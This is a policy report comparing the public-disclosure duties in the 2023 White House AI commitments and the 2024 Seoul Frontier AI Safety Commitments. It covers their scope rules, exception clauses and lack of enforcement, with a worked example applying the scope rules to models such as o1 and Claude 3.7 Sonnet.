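# The 2023 White House and 2024 Seoul Transparency Pledges as a Baseline for AI Developers' Disclosure

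## What are the two pledges, and what is a safety framework?

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have twice made joint promises to governments about how they will handle the dangers of those systems. In July 2023, US President Joe Biden's administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven companies. In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments obtained the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from sixteen companies at the AI Seoul Summit. Both texts mostly cover what companies do internally, such as testing models and guarding them against theft.

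A smaller part concerns public disclosure. In the sixth White House commitment, the White House reporting pledge, companies promise to publish a report for each significant new model within scope. In the seventh and eighth Seoul commitments, the Seoul transparency commitments, they promise to be open about how they carry out the other six and to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in checking this. The Seoul signatories also promised to publish a safety framework, a document on how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Together, these promises set a pledged minimum, the least a company must publish to keep both pledges as written.

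### Who signed, and when

In May 2023 Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to discuss the risks of AI. By 21 July the group had grown to seven companies and had a set of voluntary commitments to announce, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The administration had by then consulted twenty governments about the commitments, including those of Britain and South Korea, which later sponsored the Seoul commitments.

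The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the full text of the commitments, describes them as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The companies intended to keep them in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, brought in eight more companies that September, and the White House called the commitments a "bridge to government action". The second group was more mixed than the first, including Nvidia, which mainly designs chips, and Adobe, best known for design software. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), also has a different scope. It determines which models are covered by comparing them with the company's own most advanced model, whereas the July text compared them with the best in the industry. Apple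 became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, as the White House announced in a progress report on Biden's executive order on AI.

The Seoul signatories came from more countries. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists nine of the sixteen original signatories as American, two as South Korean, two as Emirati, and one each as Canadian, French and Chinese. On 7 February 2025, three days before the next summit opened in Paris, the UK government added four names, bringing the total to twenty. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. As of June 2026, the UK government had not changed its page again.

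| Date | Pledge | Companies that joined | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | White House | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 7 |
| 12 September 2023 | White House | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability | 15 |
| 26 July 2024 | White House | Apple | 16 |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul | United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI; South Korea: Naver, Samsung Electronics; United Arab Emirates: G42, Technology Innovation Institute; Canada: Cohere; France: Mistral AI; China: Zhipu.ai | 16 |
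| 7 February 2025 | Seoul | 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia | 20 |

Ten companies signed both pledges: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Six signed only the White House text and ten only the Seoul text, so the two pledges together cover 26 companies but commit them to different things. Apple, which signed only the White House text, has not promised a safety framework. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Seoul text, but the gap is narrower than the lists suggest because, in the preamble to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories also affirm a list of existing best practices that closely follows the eight White House commitments, including public reporting on models.

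### No penalty and no inspector

Both pledges are explicitly voluntary. Neither sets a penalty for companies that break their promises or names a body to check compliance. VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* pointed out that the White House commitments were not enforceable and added no new regulation. The Associated Press's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023) reported that some of them called for outside oversight without detailing who would do the auditing. It also quoted James Steyer, founder of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, who doubted that technology companies would act on a voluntary pledge, given their history.

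The Seoul text is firmer in one respect, because it gave each signatory until the French summit of February 2025 to publish its framework. It also asks companies to share the details they cannot make public with trusted actors, including their home governments, but no government committed to reading those details or acting on them. In the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist, welcomed the commitments and said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. In the same release, Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, said he expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough for safety.

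Garfinkel's hope depends on disclosure. Without an inspector, outsiders can hold a company to its promises only if it publishes enough for them to compare those promises with what it did.

### Model cards and system cards before July 2023

Five years before the White House reporting pledge, Margaret Mitchell and eight co-authors, most of them at Google, proposed the kind of document it calls for. Their paper, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), started from the observation that people who used a trained model had no standard way to learn how well it worked or for whom. Its main cautionary example was commercial face recognition. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that such systems failed to detect her own face, and she and other researchers then showed that the errors fell disproportionately on darker-skinned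 women. Companies had put the systems into use before anyone documented the problem.

Their remedy was the model card, a one- to two-page record that accompanies a released model. Of the nine sections they proposed, the first few identify the model, its intended uses and the uses its makers consider out of scope. The middle sections describe the test data, the performance measures and the results, broken down by groups, such as age or skin type, and by combinations of groups. The last two cover ethical considerations and caveats. They wrote example cards for a model that detects smiling faces and one that detects toxic comments.

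"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also left companies some room to withhold information. It said a card should not force anyone to reveal proprietary training techniques, and it accepted that a developer might be unable to describe its training data in any detail. The tension between openness and secrecy in both pledges already existed in 2018.

By early 2023 the leading developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were publishing longer documents with more about danger. OpenAI attached a "system card" to its *GPT-4 Technical Report*, released in March 2023. The card described the model's limitations, such as convincing but subtly false text, and its riskier abilities, such as greater skill at giving illicit advice. It also described the measures OpenAI had taken in response, covering both the model and the product around it, such as monitoring use and consulting outside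 experts. OpenAI conceded that its safeguards were limited and "remain brittle in some cases". The name differs from "model card" because a model card describes a trained model, while a system card also covers the product through which people use it. Companies do not apply this distinction strictly, and both names now refer to a document about one model or product that describes its abilities, limits, tests and intended uses.

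The White House pledge leaves open when a new release is significant enough to need its own report. Anthropic, for example, had a model card for Claude 2, which the White House counted among the models already on the market when the seven companies signed. For the next version, Claude 2.1, Anthropic published only an appendix to that card, with some new evaluations of honesty and details of new functions, explaining that 2.1 was not a new base model.

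Some of the companies that promised public reporting were thus already doing it. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* made the same point about the whole agreement, saying that leaders in the field already discussed their models' limitations and that many established companies already paid independent parties to test for safety. The article gives no count, and two good examples from two companies are weak evidence about the other five. Still, anyone who claims that the pledge caused companies to publish model cards has to account for the cards published before it.

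### What makes a model a "frontier" model

Both pledges focus on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the moment, rather than on every AI product. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* singles out this explicit focus as notable. The two pledges define the frontier slightly differently. The model-specific commitments in the July 2023 White House pledge apply only to models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4, Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2. The Seoul definition includes highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. The Seoul wording therefore covers a model that only equals the best on the market, while the White House wording does not. "Frontier model" usually has the Seoul meaning.

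"Frontier" describes how a model compares with others, so a model can lose the label just because a rival releases a better one. A company's duties under the pledges therefore depend in part on what its competitors have done.

### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a document in which a company states, before it builds its next models, which abilities would make a model dangerous and what it will do if a model turns out to have them. It differs from a model card, which describes one model that the company has already built and tested. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September under the name Responsible Scaling Policy.

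Under a safety framework, a company usually starts by picking a threat, such as biological weapons, and working out how an AI model might contribute to it. From that it sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would add seriously to the risk. It then tests its models against the threshold. If one comes close, the company must strengthen its protections against misuse and against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). If the protections fall short, the company holds back deployment and, under some frameworks, stops development too.

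One threshold in Anthropic's policy, for example, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

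Not every framework follows this pattern. The 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards at deployment, some form of accountability and a way of updating the document. Only nine set capability thresholds, and only eight give conditions for halting development. Cohere and Nvidia concentrate on risks specific to particular uses, including discrimination. The names also vary. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists "Frontier AI Frameworks" and "Safety and Security Frameworks" as alternatives, and describes the contents as tests and measures that developers "intend to implement". Because a framework is a statement of plans, outsiders need further publications to learn whether the company followed them.

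METR sorts the contents of frameworks into nine common elements, and public disclosure is not one of them. Some frameworks do include disclosure terms, which are clauses on what the company will make public, when, and with what exceptions. Many of these terms have an exception clause, which lets the company withhold information, for instance because publishing it would raise the risk or reveal trade secrets.

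Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed the Seoul commitments, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The other thirteen of the sixteen original signatories had to write one from scratch to meet the commitment. Anthropic kept revising its framework, and METR's *Published company policies* dates the second major version to October 2024.

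### Timeline, July 2023 to February 2025

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies agree to the White House commitments |
| 12 September 2023 | Eight more companies join them |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first safety framework |
| October 2023 | Biden issues an executive order on AI that builds on the commitments |
| November 2023 | Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park |
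| By the end of 2023 | OpenAI adopts its Preparedness Framework |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies agree to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments as the Seoul summit opens |
| 26 July 2024 | Apple joins the White House commitments |
| October 2024 | Anthropic issues version 2.0 of its framework |
| 7 February 2025 | Four more companies join the Seoul commitments |
| 10 February 2025 | The AI Action Summit opens in Paris, the deadline for the Seoul signatories' frameworks |

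## What did companies promise the White House they would publish?

The White House reporting pledge consists of a one-line heading and three sentences. In the first sentence, the companies accept that users should understand the known capabilities and limitations of the AI systems they use. In the second, they commit to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". The third lists what these reports should include:

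1. the safety evaluations the company conducted, including those for dangerous capabilities if it is responsible to disclose them;
2. significant limitations in performance that affect which uses are appropriate;
3. a discussion of the model's effects on societal risks, such as fairness and bias;
4. the results of the adversarial testing by which the company judged whether the model was fit to deploy.

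The heading also mentions the model's capabilities and its appropriate and inappropriate uses, which are not in the list. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) combined the heading and the list into seven separate items to report: capabilities, limitations, appropriate uses, inappropriate uses, safety evaluations, societal risks and adversarial testing.

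The pledge calls for a report only when a model is released publicly, so a company need not publish anything about a powerful model that it keeps for its own staff. The release must also be "significant", a word the White House did not define. The fourth item on the list calls for the "results" of adversarial testing, but the first calls only for the safety evaluations "conducted". A company could argue that naming its evaluations is enough, although a list of tests without results would do little to help users understand a model's limitations.

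### How the companies test their models

In the first White House commitment, the companies promise red-teaming, which means having people deliberately try to make a model misbehave or do harm. They also promise to disclose their "red-teaming and safety procedures" in the same reports, which the White House calls transparency reports in this commitment. Readers should therefore learn how a company tested its model as well as what it found.

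Commitment 1 also determines much of what a company will have to report. For every major release within scope, red-teamers, including independent experts, must give significant attention to five areas:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as making weapons easier to develop;
- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in software;
- the effects of connecting the model to tools and other systems, including control of physical systems;
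- the model's capacity to copy itself;
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination.

A company that keeps commitment 1 will have findings in all five areas, and it may hesitate to publish some of them.

The other commitments involve no comparable disclosure. Under commitment 2, for example, companies share information about risks with one another and with governments, but not necessarily with the public. Wang and colleagues point out that, apart from the reporting pledge, the companies never promised to publish the information that would show whether they were keeping their commitments.

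### The exception for dangerous capabilities

Companies promised to report dangerous-capability evaluations only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". An exception is reasonable because, if testers find that a model can help someone make a weapon, a full account of how they got that help could be useful to someone trying to make one.

But under this clause, the company alone decides what is responsible. It does not have to tell readers that it left something out or give the missing results to anyone else. The closest the companies come to filling this gap is Commitment 2, where they promise to work towards sharing information on dangerous capabilities with governments, but they do not promise to hand over the particular results they kept out of a report.

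The scope of the exception is also unclear. The White House attached it to the first item on the list, safety evaluations, but not to the fourth, the results of adversarial testing. Red-teaming a model to see whether it will help with biological weapons is both a dangerous-capability evaluation and adversarial testing. On a strict reading, a company must publish results under the fourth item that it may withhold under the first. A company would probably apply the exception to both, and the document doesn't rule that out.

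The preamble to the July document has no such exception. The White House listed three principles there, and under "safety" it described a duty to test AI systems, assess their biological, cybersecurity and societal risks, submit them to outside testing, and make "the results of those assessments public".

The preamble's sentence is a much stronger promise than commitment 6, but it is doubtful that the companies made it. The preamble gives the administration's account of what companies owe the public, while the numbered list contains what the companies agreed to do. The September document has no preamble, so that sentence does not apply to the second group of companies. The public summaries were also simpler than the commitments. In its September fact sheet, the White House wrote that the reports would cover both security and societal risks but did not mention that companies could withhold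 some of the findings.

### No deadline, format or checker

The pledge set no deadline for publishing a report. A report should come out with the model, or soon after, if users are to understand the systems they use, but a company that published one six months later would still have kept the pledge as written. The pledge also does not require a company to update its report if it later changes the model or discovers a new problem.

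The White House also set no template, minimum length or level of detail, and the pledge does not require the report to be a single document. A long system card would count, and so might a short model card or a blog post, if it covered the required contents.

No outsider had to approve the report or the release. The companies had to report risks such as bias or inappropriate use but did not have to eliminate them, as Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* pointed out. A company could publicly report that its model was seriously biased, release it anyway, and still keep the reporting pledge.

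The one possible route to enforcement was through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that companies could face action under this law if they broke their public commitments. The FTC had treated broken public promises as possible violations before, and had said that it would watch what generative AI companies told the public. But the pledge was so vague that such a case would be difficult. The FTC would have a much better chance against a company that published nothing than against one that published a thin report late.

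Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, and two of them separately answered each question for all sixteen signatories. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, about 76 per cent, before the team discussed the rest. The team attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording, though companies also varied in how much detail they published. The 76 per cent figure covers all eight commitments, and the reporting pledge is more concrete than some of the others, such as the promise to protect children. Still, if two researchers with a detailed scoring guide disagreed on a quarter of the answers, companies can easily disagree in good faith about what the commitments require.

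### Which models the pledge covers

The reporting pledge covers only models "overall more powerful" than a point of comparison. The White House chose the "current industry frontier" for the July group and the most advanced model "produced by the company making the commitment" for the September group.

The September rule usually covers more releases. A model more powerful than every model on the market is also more powerful than its developer's earlier releases, but a company can improve on its last model and still be behind a rival. Under the September rule, Cohere would have to publish a report on its best model so far even if that model were far weaker than GPT-4, while under the July rule Google would not have to publish one until it released a model more powerful than any other on the market.

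This result is odd because the July group included the companies with the most powerful models. The White House did not explain the change. A likely explanation is that most of the second group were not competing to build the most powerful general-purpose model, so the July rule would have given them almost nothing to report.

The September rule has its own loophole. A company compares a new model with the best it has "produced", which could include a model it has never released. A company that kept its strongest model private could therefore release a weaker one without a report.

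The reporting pledge is identical in both documents, but the September companies agreed to looser terms elsewhere. Their red-teamers need to cover the five risk areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The introduction to the September document adds that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI. Both changes make it easier for a company to justify leaving a particular risk out of its report.

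#### Did the September wording replace the July wording?

The White House's September documents do not amend what the first seven companies agreed to in July. The September text does not mention those companies, and the fact sheet describes "a second round" of commitments from eight companies, which it names. Wang and colleagues write that the White House "modified" the scope of the commitments in September, which could suggest that the new rule applied to all the companies, but neither document supports that reading.

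The 2023 documents are better read as setting two scope rules, the July rule for the first seven companies and a wider September rule for the second group. They do not make clear which rule Apple accepted when it joined in July 2024. A company could follow the September rule voluntarily, and outsiders may reasonably prefer it as a standard. But an outsider who accuses one of the first seven companies of breaking its promise has to show that the July rule covered the model in question.

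#### What does "current" mean?

The July wording also doesn't make clear which date "current industry frontier" refers to, and this matters more as time passes. The phrase could mean the frontier on 21 July 2023, when GPT-4 was among the leading models, or the frontier on the day a company releases its new model.

If the frontier is fixed at July 2023, the pledge covers every later model that is more powerful than GPT-4 was then. Within two years that included many small and cheap models, and only the word "significant" could exclude them. If the frontier moves, the pledge covers only models that take the overall lead.

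The moving frontier seems the more natural reading, because a frontier normally moves and the companies intended the commitments to last until regulation replaced them. However, the White House named specific models and referred to those "currently released", which suggests a fixed date. The example below uses the moving frontier, but the choice makes a large difference.

### A worked example: o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet

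Neither document names a way to measure how powerful a model is. One possible measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, though the companies did not agree to use it. The index combines a model's scores on many standard tests, called benchmarks, into a single number for general capability. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and a model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score.

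The table applies both scope rules to six models, using the scores Epoch AI lists. It compares each model's score with the highest earlier score from any company and the highest earlier score from the same company.

| Model | Release | Score | Best earlier score, any company | Best earlier score, same company | July rule | September rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 129.0 | 130.0 | 122.5 | Outside | Inside |
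| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 142.7 | 136.6 | 136.6 | Inside | Inside |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 141.8 | 142.7 | 134.3 | Outside | Inside |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 137.6 | 142.7 | 142.7 | Outside | Outside |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2025 | 144.9 | 142.7 | 136.3 | Inside | Inside |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 137.5 | 144.9 | 142.7 | Outside | Outside |

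OpenAI's o1 is clearly within scope under both rules, because it scored about six points more than any earlier model and the previous record also belonged to OpenAI. The only doubt comes from the word "produced". Epoch AI dates the publication of o3, a stronger OpenAI model, to 20 December 2024, three days after the version of o1 in the table, although OpenAI did not release o3 until the following April. If o3 already existed when o1 came out, a very literal reading of the September rule could exclude o1.

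Claude 3.7 Sonnet falls under the September rule because it scored 7.5 points above Anthropic's previous best model. But Anthropic signed in July, and the model falls outside the July rule because it scored 0.9 points below o1. On this reading, Anthropic had not promised to publish a report on it.

That conclusion depends on a very small gap. Epoch AI gives a range of 140.1 to 147.9 for o1 and 139.3 to 147.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the index cannot reliably show which model is stronger. The comparison with Anthropic's earlier model is much more reliable, though those ranges also overlap slightly. The scores also change as Epoch AI adds data, and some of the results come from the developers. Epoch AI runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards to offset this, but a company deciding whether to write a report on the day of a release would not have results this settled.

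Whether the rules cover a model can depend on how its power is measured. GPT-4.5 is outside both rules on the index, because it scored lower than o1. Both rules would cover it if power were judged by the scale of training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 3.8 × 10²⁶ calculations to train it, more than its estimate for any earlier model in the same table. "Overall more powerful" could refer to either measure, and each company decides which to use.

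If "current" refers to July 2023 instead, the July column applies, and all six models would be within scope because they score higher than the original GPT-4 (125.8).

#### How often would the July rule apply?

With a moving frontier, the July rule would have required no reports from the first seven companies in the pledge's first seven months. GPT-4 held the top position on the index from March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in early 2024. Claude 2.1, for which Anthropic published only an appendix, scored slightly lower than Claude 2, so neither rule would have covered it.

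According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times after Claude 3 Opus took it, and the median leading model stayed on top for about seven weeks. A rule that covers only new leaders would therefore still apply to a fair number of releases, but only from the few companies whose models took the lead.

On this reading, the pledge never required Meta to publish a report for any of its Llama models, because none of them led the index at release. This gap matters because Meta published the models' weights. Once anyone can download a model, its developer can no longer withdraw it or control how people modify it, which makes information about its risks at release more valuable.

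### First reactions

Tim Fist, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, noticed the commitments' narrow scope within days. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), he pointed out that they would not apply to new systems only as capable as GPT-4, or apparently to systems built for narrower purposes. He thought regulating narrower systems would also be important, but saw little prospect of voluntary commitments for them because far more companies can build them. He still considered the agreement meaningful because the seven signatories included most of the organisations able to build the most advanced models.

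Fist also wanted a way for companies to prove that they had kept particular commitments, especially on security, where a company can meet a commitment on paper without doing it well enough to reduce the risk. His colleague Paul Scharre called the commitments a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation. Scharre's sharpest criticism was of the commitment on model weights, which allowed companies to release them if they intended to and had considered the security risks. He called this "a gaping hole", noting that an uncensored version of one of Meta's Llama 2 models had appeared online within a day of the model's release.

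The CNAS researchers commented on most of the White House announcement, often line by line, but not on the line about public reporting. They focused on testing, security and watermarking.

Others wanted legislation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, noted in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that the White House had not explained how it would hold the companies accountable. Its deputy director, Caitriona Fitzgerald, said that voluntary commitments were "not enough when it comes to Big Tech" and called for enforceable rules from Congress and federal regulators. Paul Barrett of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights welcomed the promise to test models before release, but told VentureBeat that Congress also needed to promptly pass a law requiring transparency, among other things.

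## What did the Seoul commitments add on transparency?

At Seoul in May 2024, ten months after the first White House announcement, companies promised a different kind of disclosure. The White House reporting pledge concerns one model at a time, and a company owes the public nothing until it releases that model. The Seoul signatories promised to publish their general method for handling severe risks and then to keep the public informed about how they apply it. They accepted four duties of disclosure:

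1. to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the French summit of February 2025;
2. to tell the public, with reasons, when they change their approach to the commitments;
3. to be publicly transparent about how they carry out commitments I to VI (commitment VII);
4. to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess the risks of their models, the adequacy of their framework and their adherence to it (commitment VIII).

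### The framework and its updates

In the preamble, the signatories undertake to follow the eight numbered commitments and "to demonstrate how they have achieved this" by publishing a framework. The preamble doesn't list the framework's contents. For those, a reader has to turn to commitments II to IV, under which a company:

- sets out the thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable, explains how it chose them and gives specific examples;
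- describes how it will find and apply safeguards that keep risks below the thresholds;
- sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, which in the extreme means not developing or deploying the model at all.

None of these three commitments uses the word "publish", so a company could argue that it committed to publishing a framework but not its thresholds. The UK government took the opposite view in the press release announcing the commitments, writing that the frameworks would outline when risks would be "deemed intolerable".

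Because a framework is mostly a statement of plans, publishing one is a strange way to "demonstrate" that a company has acted responsibly.

The signatories also had little official guidance on how to write the document. On 5 February 2025, five days before the French summit opened, researchers at Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, posted a 38-page summary of current thinking. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) divided a framework into risk assessment, risk mitigation and governance.

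The Seoul signatories expected their approaches to evolve with the science, and they promised to be open about any change, "including their reasons, through public updates". The White House text has no equivalent duty. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said the company was particularly glad to endorse the emphasis on refining approaches. The duty is modest, however, because a company need not announce a change before making it and may weaken its framework as well as strengthen it. A company that drops a safeguard because a competitor has none still keeps the promise if it publicly admits this.

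### What commitment VII covers

Commitment VII asks for "public transparency on the implementation of the above (I-VI)". The important word is "implementation". A framework describes what a company plans to do, while commitment VII concerns what it is doing. The six earlier commitments cover a lot of ground, and reading them one by one gives an idea of what a conscientious company would tell the public:

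- whether it assessed the risks of a particular model before deploying it (commitment I);
- how close the model came to a threshold, which companies promise to monitor (commitment II);
- which safeguards it applied, and whether they kept the risk below the threshold (commitments III and IV);
- what it is doing to improve its methods of assessment and mitigation (commitment V);
- who inside the company is responsible for all this, and with what resources (commitment VI).

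This would be more informative than most reports published under the White House pledge. It could also cover models that a company never releases, because commitment I applies throughout a model's life and, "as appropriate", during training.

The signatories promised "transparency" rather than this list, and they set no format, date or frequency. Under the heading above commitments VII and VIII, their approaches need only be "appropriately transparent", and the phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in the numbered commitments. A company could argue that publishing a framework satisfies commitment VII, because the framework is how signatories "demonstrate" what they have achieved. The wording allows that reading, but it would make the commitment nearly redundant, which is a good reason to reject it.

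This vagueness mattered in a dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model on 25 March 2025 and, according to TIME, published no detailed information on its safety tests for over a month. Fortune (2025) cited the pledge of public transparency against Google that April. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that 60 British lawmakers had signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. PauseAI, the campaign group that published the letter, called the release a violation in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul.

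Google had promised to assess the model's risks before deploying it, so it should have had findings to share on the day of release. The Seoul text did not require it to share them that day, or within a month. The lawmakers were right that late information is much less useful to people already using the model, but Google could still defend itself by pointing to the wording. The British government did not settle the question. When asked in July 2025 how the government would ensure that signatories honoured their commitments, Feryal Clark, then a junior technology minister, said it expected them to "stand by their agreements". She added that the AI Security Institute, as AISI was by then called, was discussing the frameworks with developers (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

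### What happened to the White House list

In the Seoul preamble, the signatories also "affirm their commitment to implement current best practices". Eight practices follow, in the same order as the eight White House commitments and in nearly the same words as their headings. The sixth is to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use".

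The signatories copied only the first half of the White House heading, dropping its call to discuss societal risks such as effects on fairness and bias. Neither "fairness" nor "bias" appears in the Seoul text. They also left out the three sentences that explained the commitment, so the Seoul preamble doesn't require a report for every significant new release or list what a report must contain. A company could describe a model's abilities and intended uses in a few paragraphs, leave out its safety evaluations and adversarial testing results, and still do what the preamble asks.

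The omission also removed the White House exception for dangerous capabilities. Commitment VII has its own exception, but it covers the implementation of commitments I to VI, not the list of best practices. The preamble's reporting promise is therefore unconditional, though it requires so little that a company would seldom need an exception.

The phrase "current best practices" could be read to include the missing contents. By May 2024 leading developers were publishing system cards with test results, and a company that affirms best practice arguably ought to match them. But the signatories did not name any document as the standard, so anyone making this argument would first have to establish what the best practice was.

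The omission changed little for the ten companies that signed both pledges, since the fuller White House wording still applied to them. It matters for the ten that signed only at Seoul, including xAI, Mistral AI and Samsung Electronics, because the line in the preamble is their only joint promise to report on the abilities and limits of individual models.

### The two texts compared

| | White House reporting pledge | Seoul framework and updates | Seoul commitments VII and VIII |
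|---|---|---|---|
| What must a company publish? | A report | A safety framework, then public updates when its approach changes | Information in no set form, and an explanation of any part outsiders play |
| About what? | One model: safety evaluations, limitations, societal risks, results of adversarial testing | The company's method: thresholds, safeguards, and its plans if a model reaches a threshold | How the company carries out commitments I to VI, and who outside it assesses its risks, framework and adherence |
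| When? | For each significant new public release, with no deadline | Framework by February 2025; no deadline for updates | No date or frequency |
| Exceptions | Evaluations, such as those for dangerous capabilities, that it would not be responsible to disclose | None stated | VII: information that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, with a balancing test. VIII: none stated |
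| Which models? | More powerful than the industry frontier (July group) or the company's own best (September group) | Those that match or exceed the most advanced | Those that match or exceed the most advanced |
| Which companies? | 16, of which 14 are American | 20, of which 11 are American | 20, of which 11 are American |

The table leaves out the Seoul list of best practices, which adds a line on public reporting but does not give a date or specify what the reports should contain.

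### The exception clause in commitment VII

Commitment VII lets a company withhold information if publishing it would raise risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit: 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) quoted the clause on the day of the announcement and called the transparency commitment "limited".

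The Seoul exception is wider than the White House one in two ways. The White House exception covers only safety evaluations, whereas the Seoul signatories may apply theirs to anything about how they carry out commitments I to VI. The Seoul exception also lets signatories withhold information for commercial reasons, which the White House text does not offer as grounds for withholding any part of the report.

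In other respects the Seoul clause is better drafted. The White House companies could withhold whatever was not "responsible" to disclose, with no indication of how to decide. The Seoul signatories have to weigh the harm of publishing against the benefit to society, and the exception applies only "insofar as" publishing would do that harm. Suppose a company tests a model and finds it close to the threshold for helping someone make a biological weapon. On a fair reading, the company should publish that finding, because the public would learn a lot from it and an attacker would gain very little. It should withhold the prompts that drew out the dangerous answers, because those could help an attacker.

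The grammar, however, leaves it unclear whether the "disproportionate" test applies to both reasons for withholding information or only to the commercial one. If it applies only to the commercial one, a company may withhold any information that would increase risk at all, however useful it would be to the public. The signatories probably meant the test to apply to both, since almost any detail about a safeguard helps an attacker slightly, and the narrower reading would let companies withhold nearly everything.

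A more serious problem is that each company applies the test to itself. A company might have only three people assigned to test for severe risks. Commitment VI concerns sufficient resources, so the size of the team falls within commitment VII, and the public would have good reason to want to know it. The company could call staffing numbers commercially sensitive because rivals could use them to infer its priorities. Its own managers would then weigh embarrassment and competitive harm to the company against a benefit to everyone else. They would not have to publish their reasoning or even mention that they had left the number out, so an outsider couldn't tell whether the company weighed the question carefully or never considered it.

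Companies should still share the details they withhold from the public with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate". The UK government text defines a home government by the location of a company's headquarters, so Britain, a sponsor of the commitments, is not the home government of any of the twenty signatories. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Britain could still receive these details as another trusted actor, but experience before the summit was discouraging. Computer Weekly cited a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four developers that had agreed to give AISI access to models before release had not yet done so.

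### Commitment VIII and the words "if at all"

In commitment VIII, the signatories promised to explain "how, if at all" external actors take part in assessing risks, safety plans and whether the company follows those plans. A company could satisfy it by writing "No external party is involved in any of these processes", without saying why. Wilhelm (2025), in *AI Policy Corner*, therefore overstates the commitment by summarising it as an expectation that companies engage outsiders in these assessments.

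Such a company might fall short of other parts of the text. The list of best practices includes external red-teaming, commitment I calls for companies to consider results from independent evaluators "as appropriate", and commitment II calls for input on thresholds from trusted actors. But these all concern risk assessment or the setting of thresholds. No other commitment points towards an outside check on whether the company follows its framework, which is the subject of the last part of commitment VIII.

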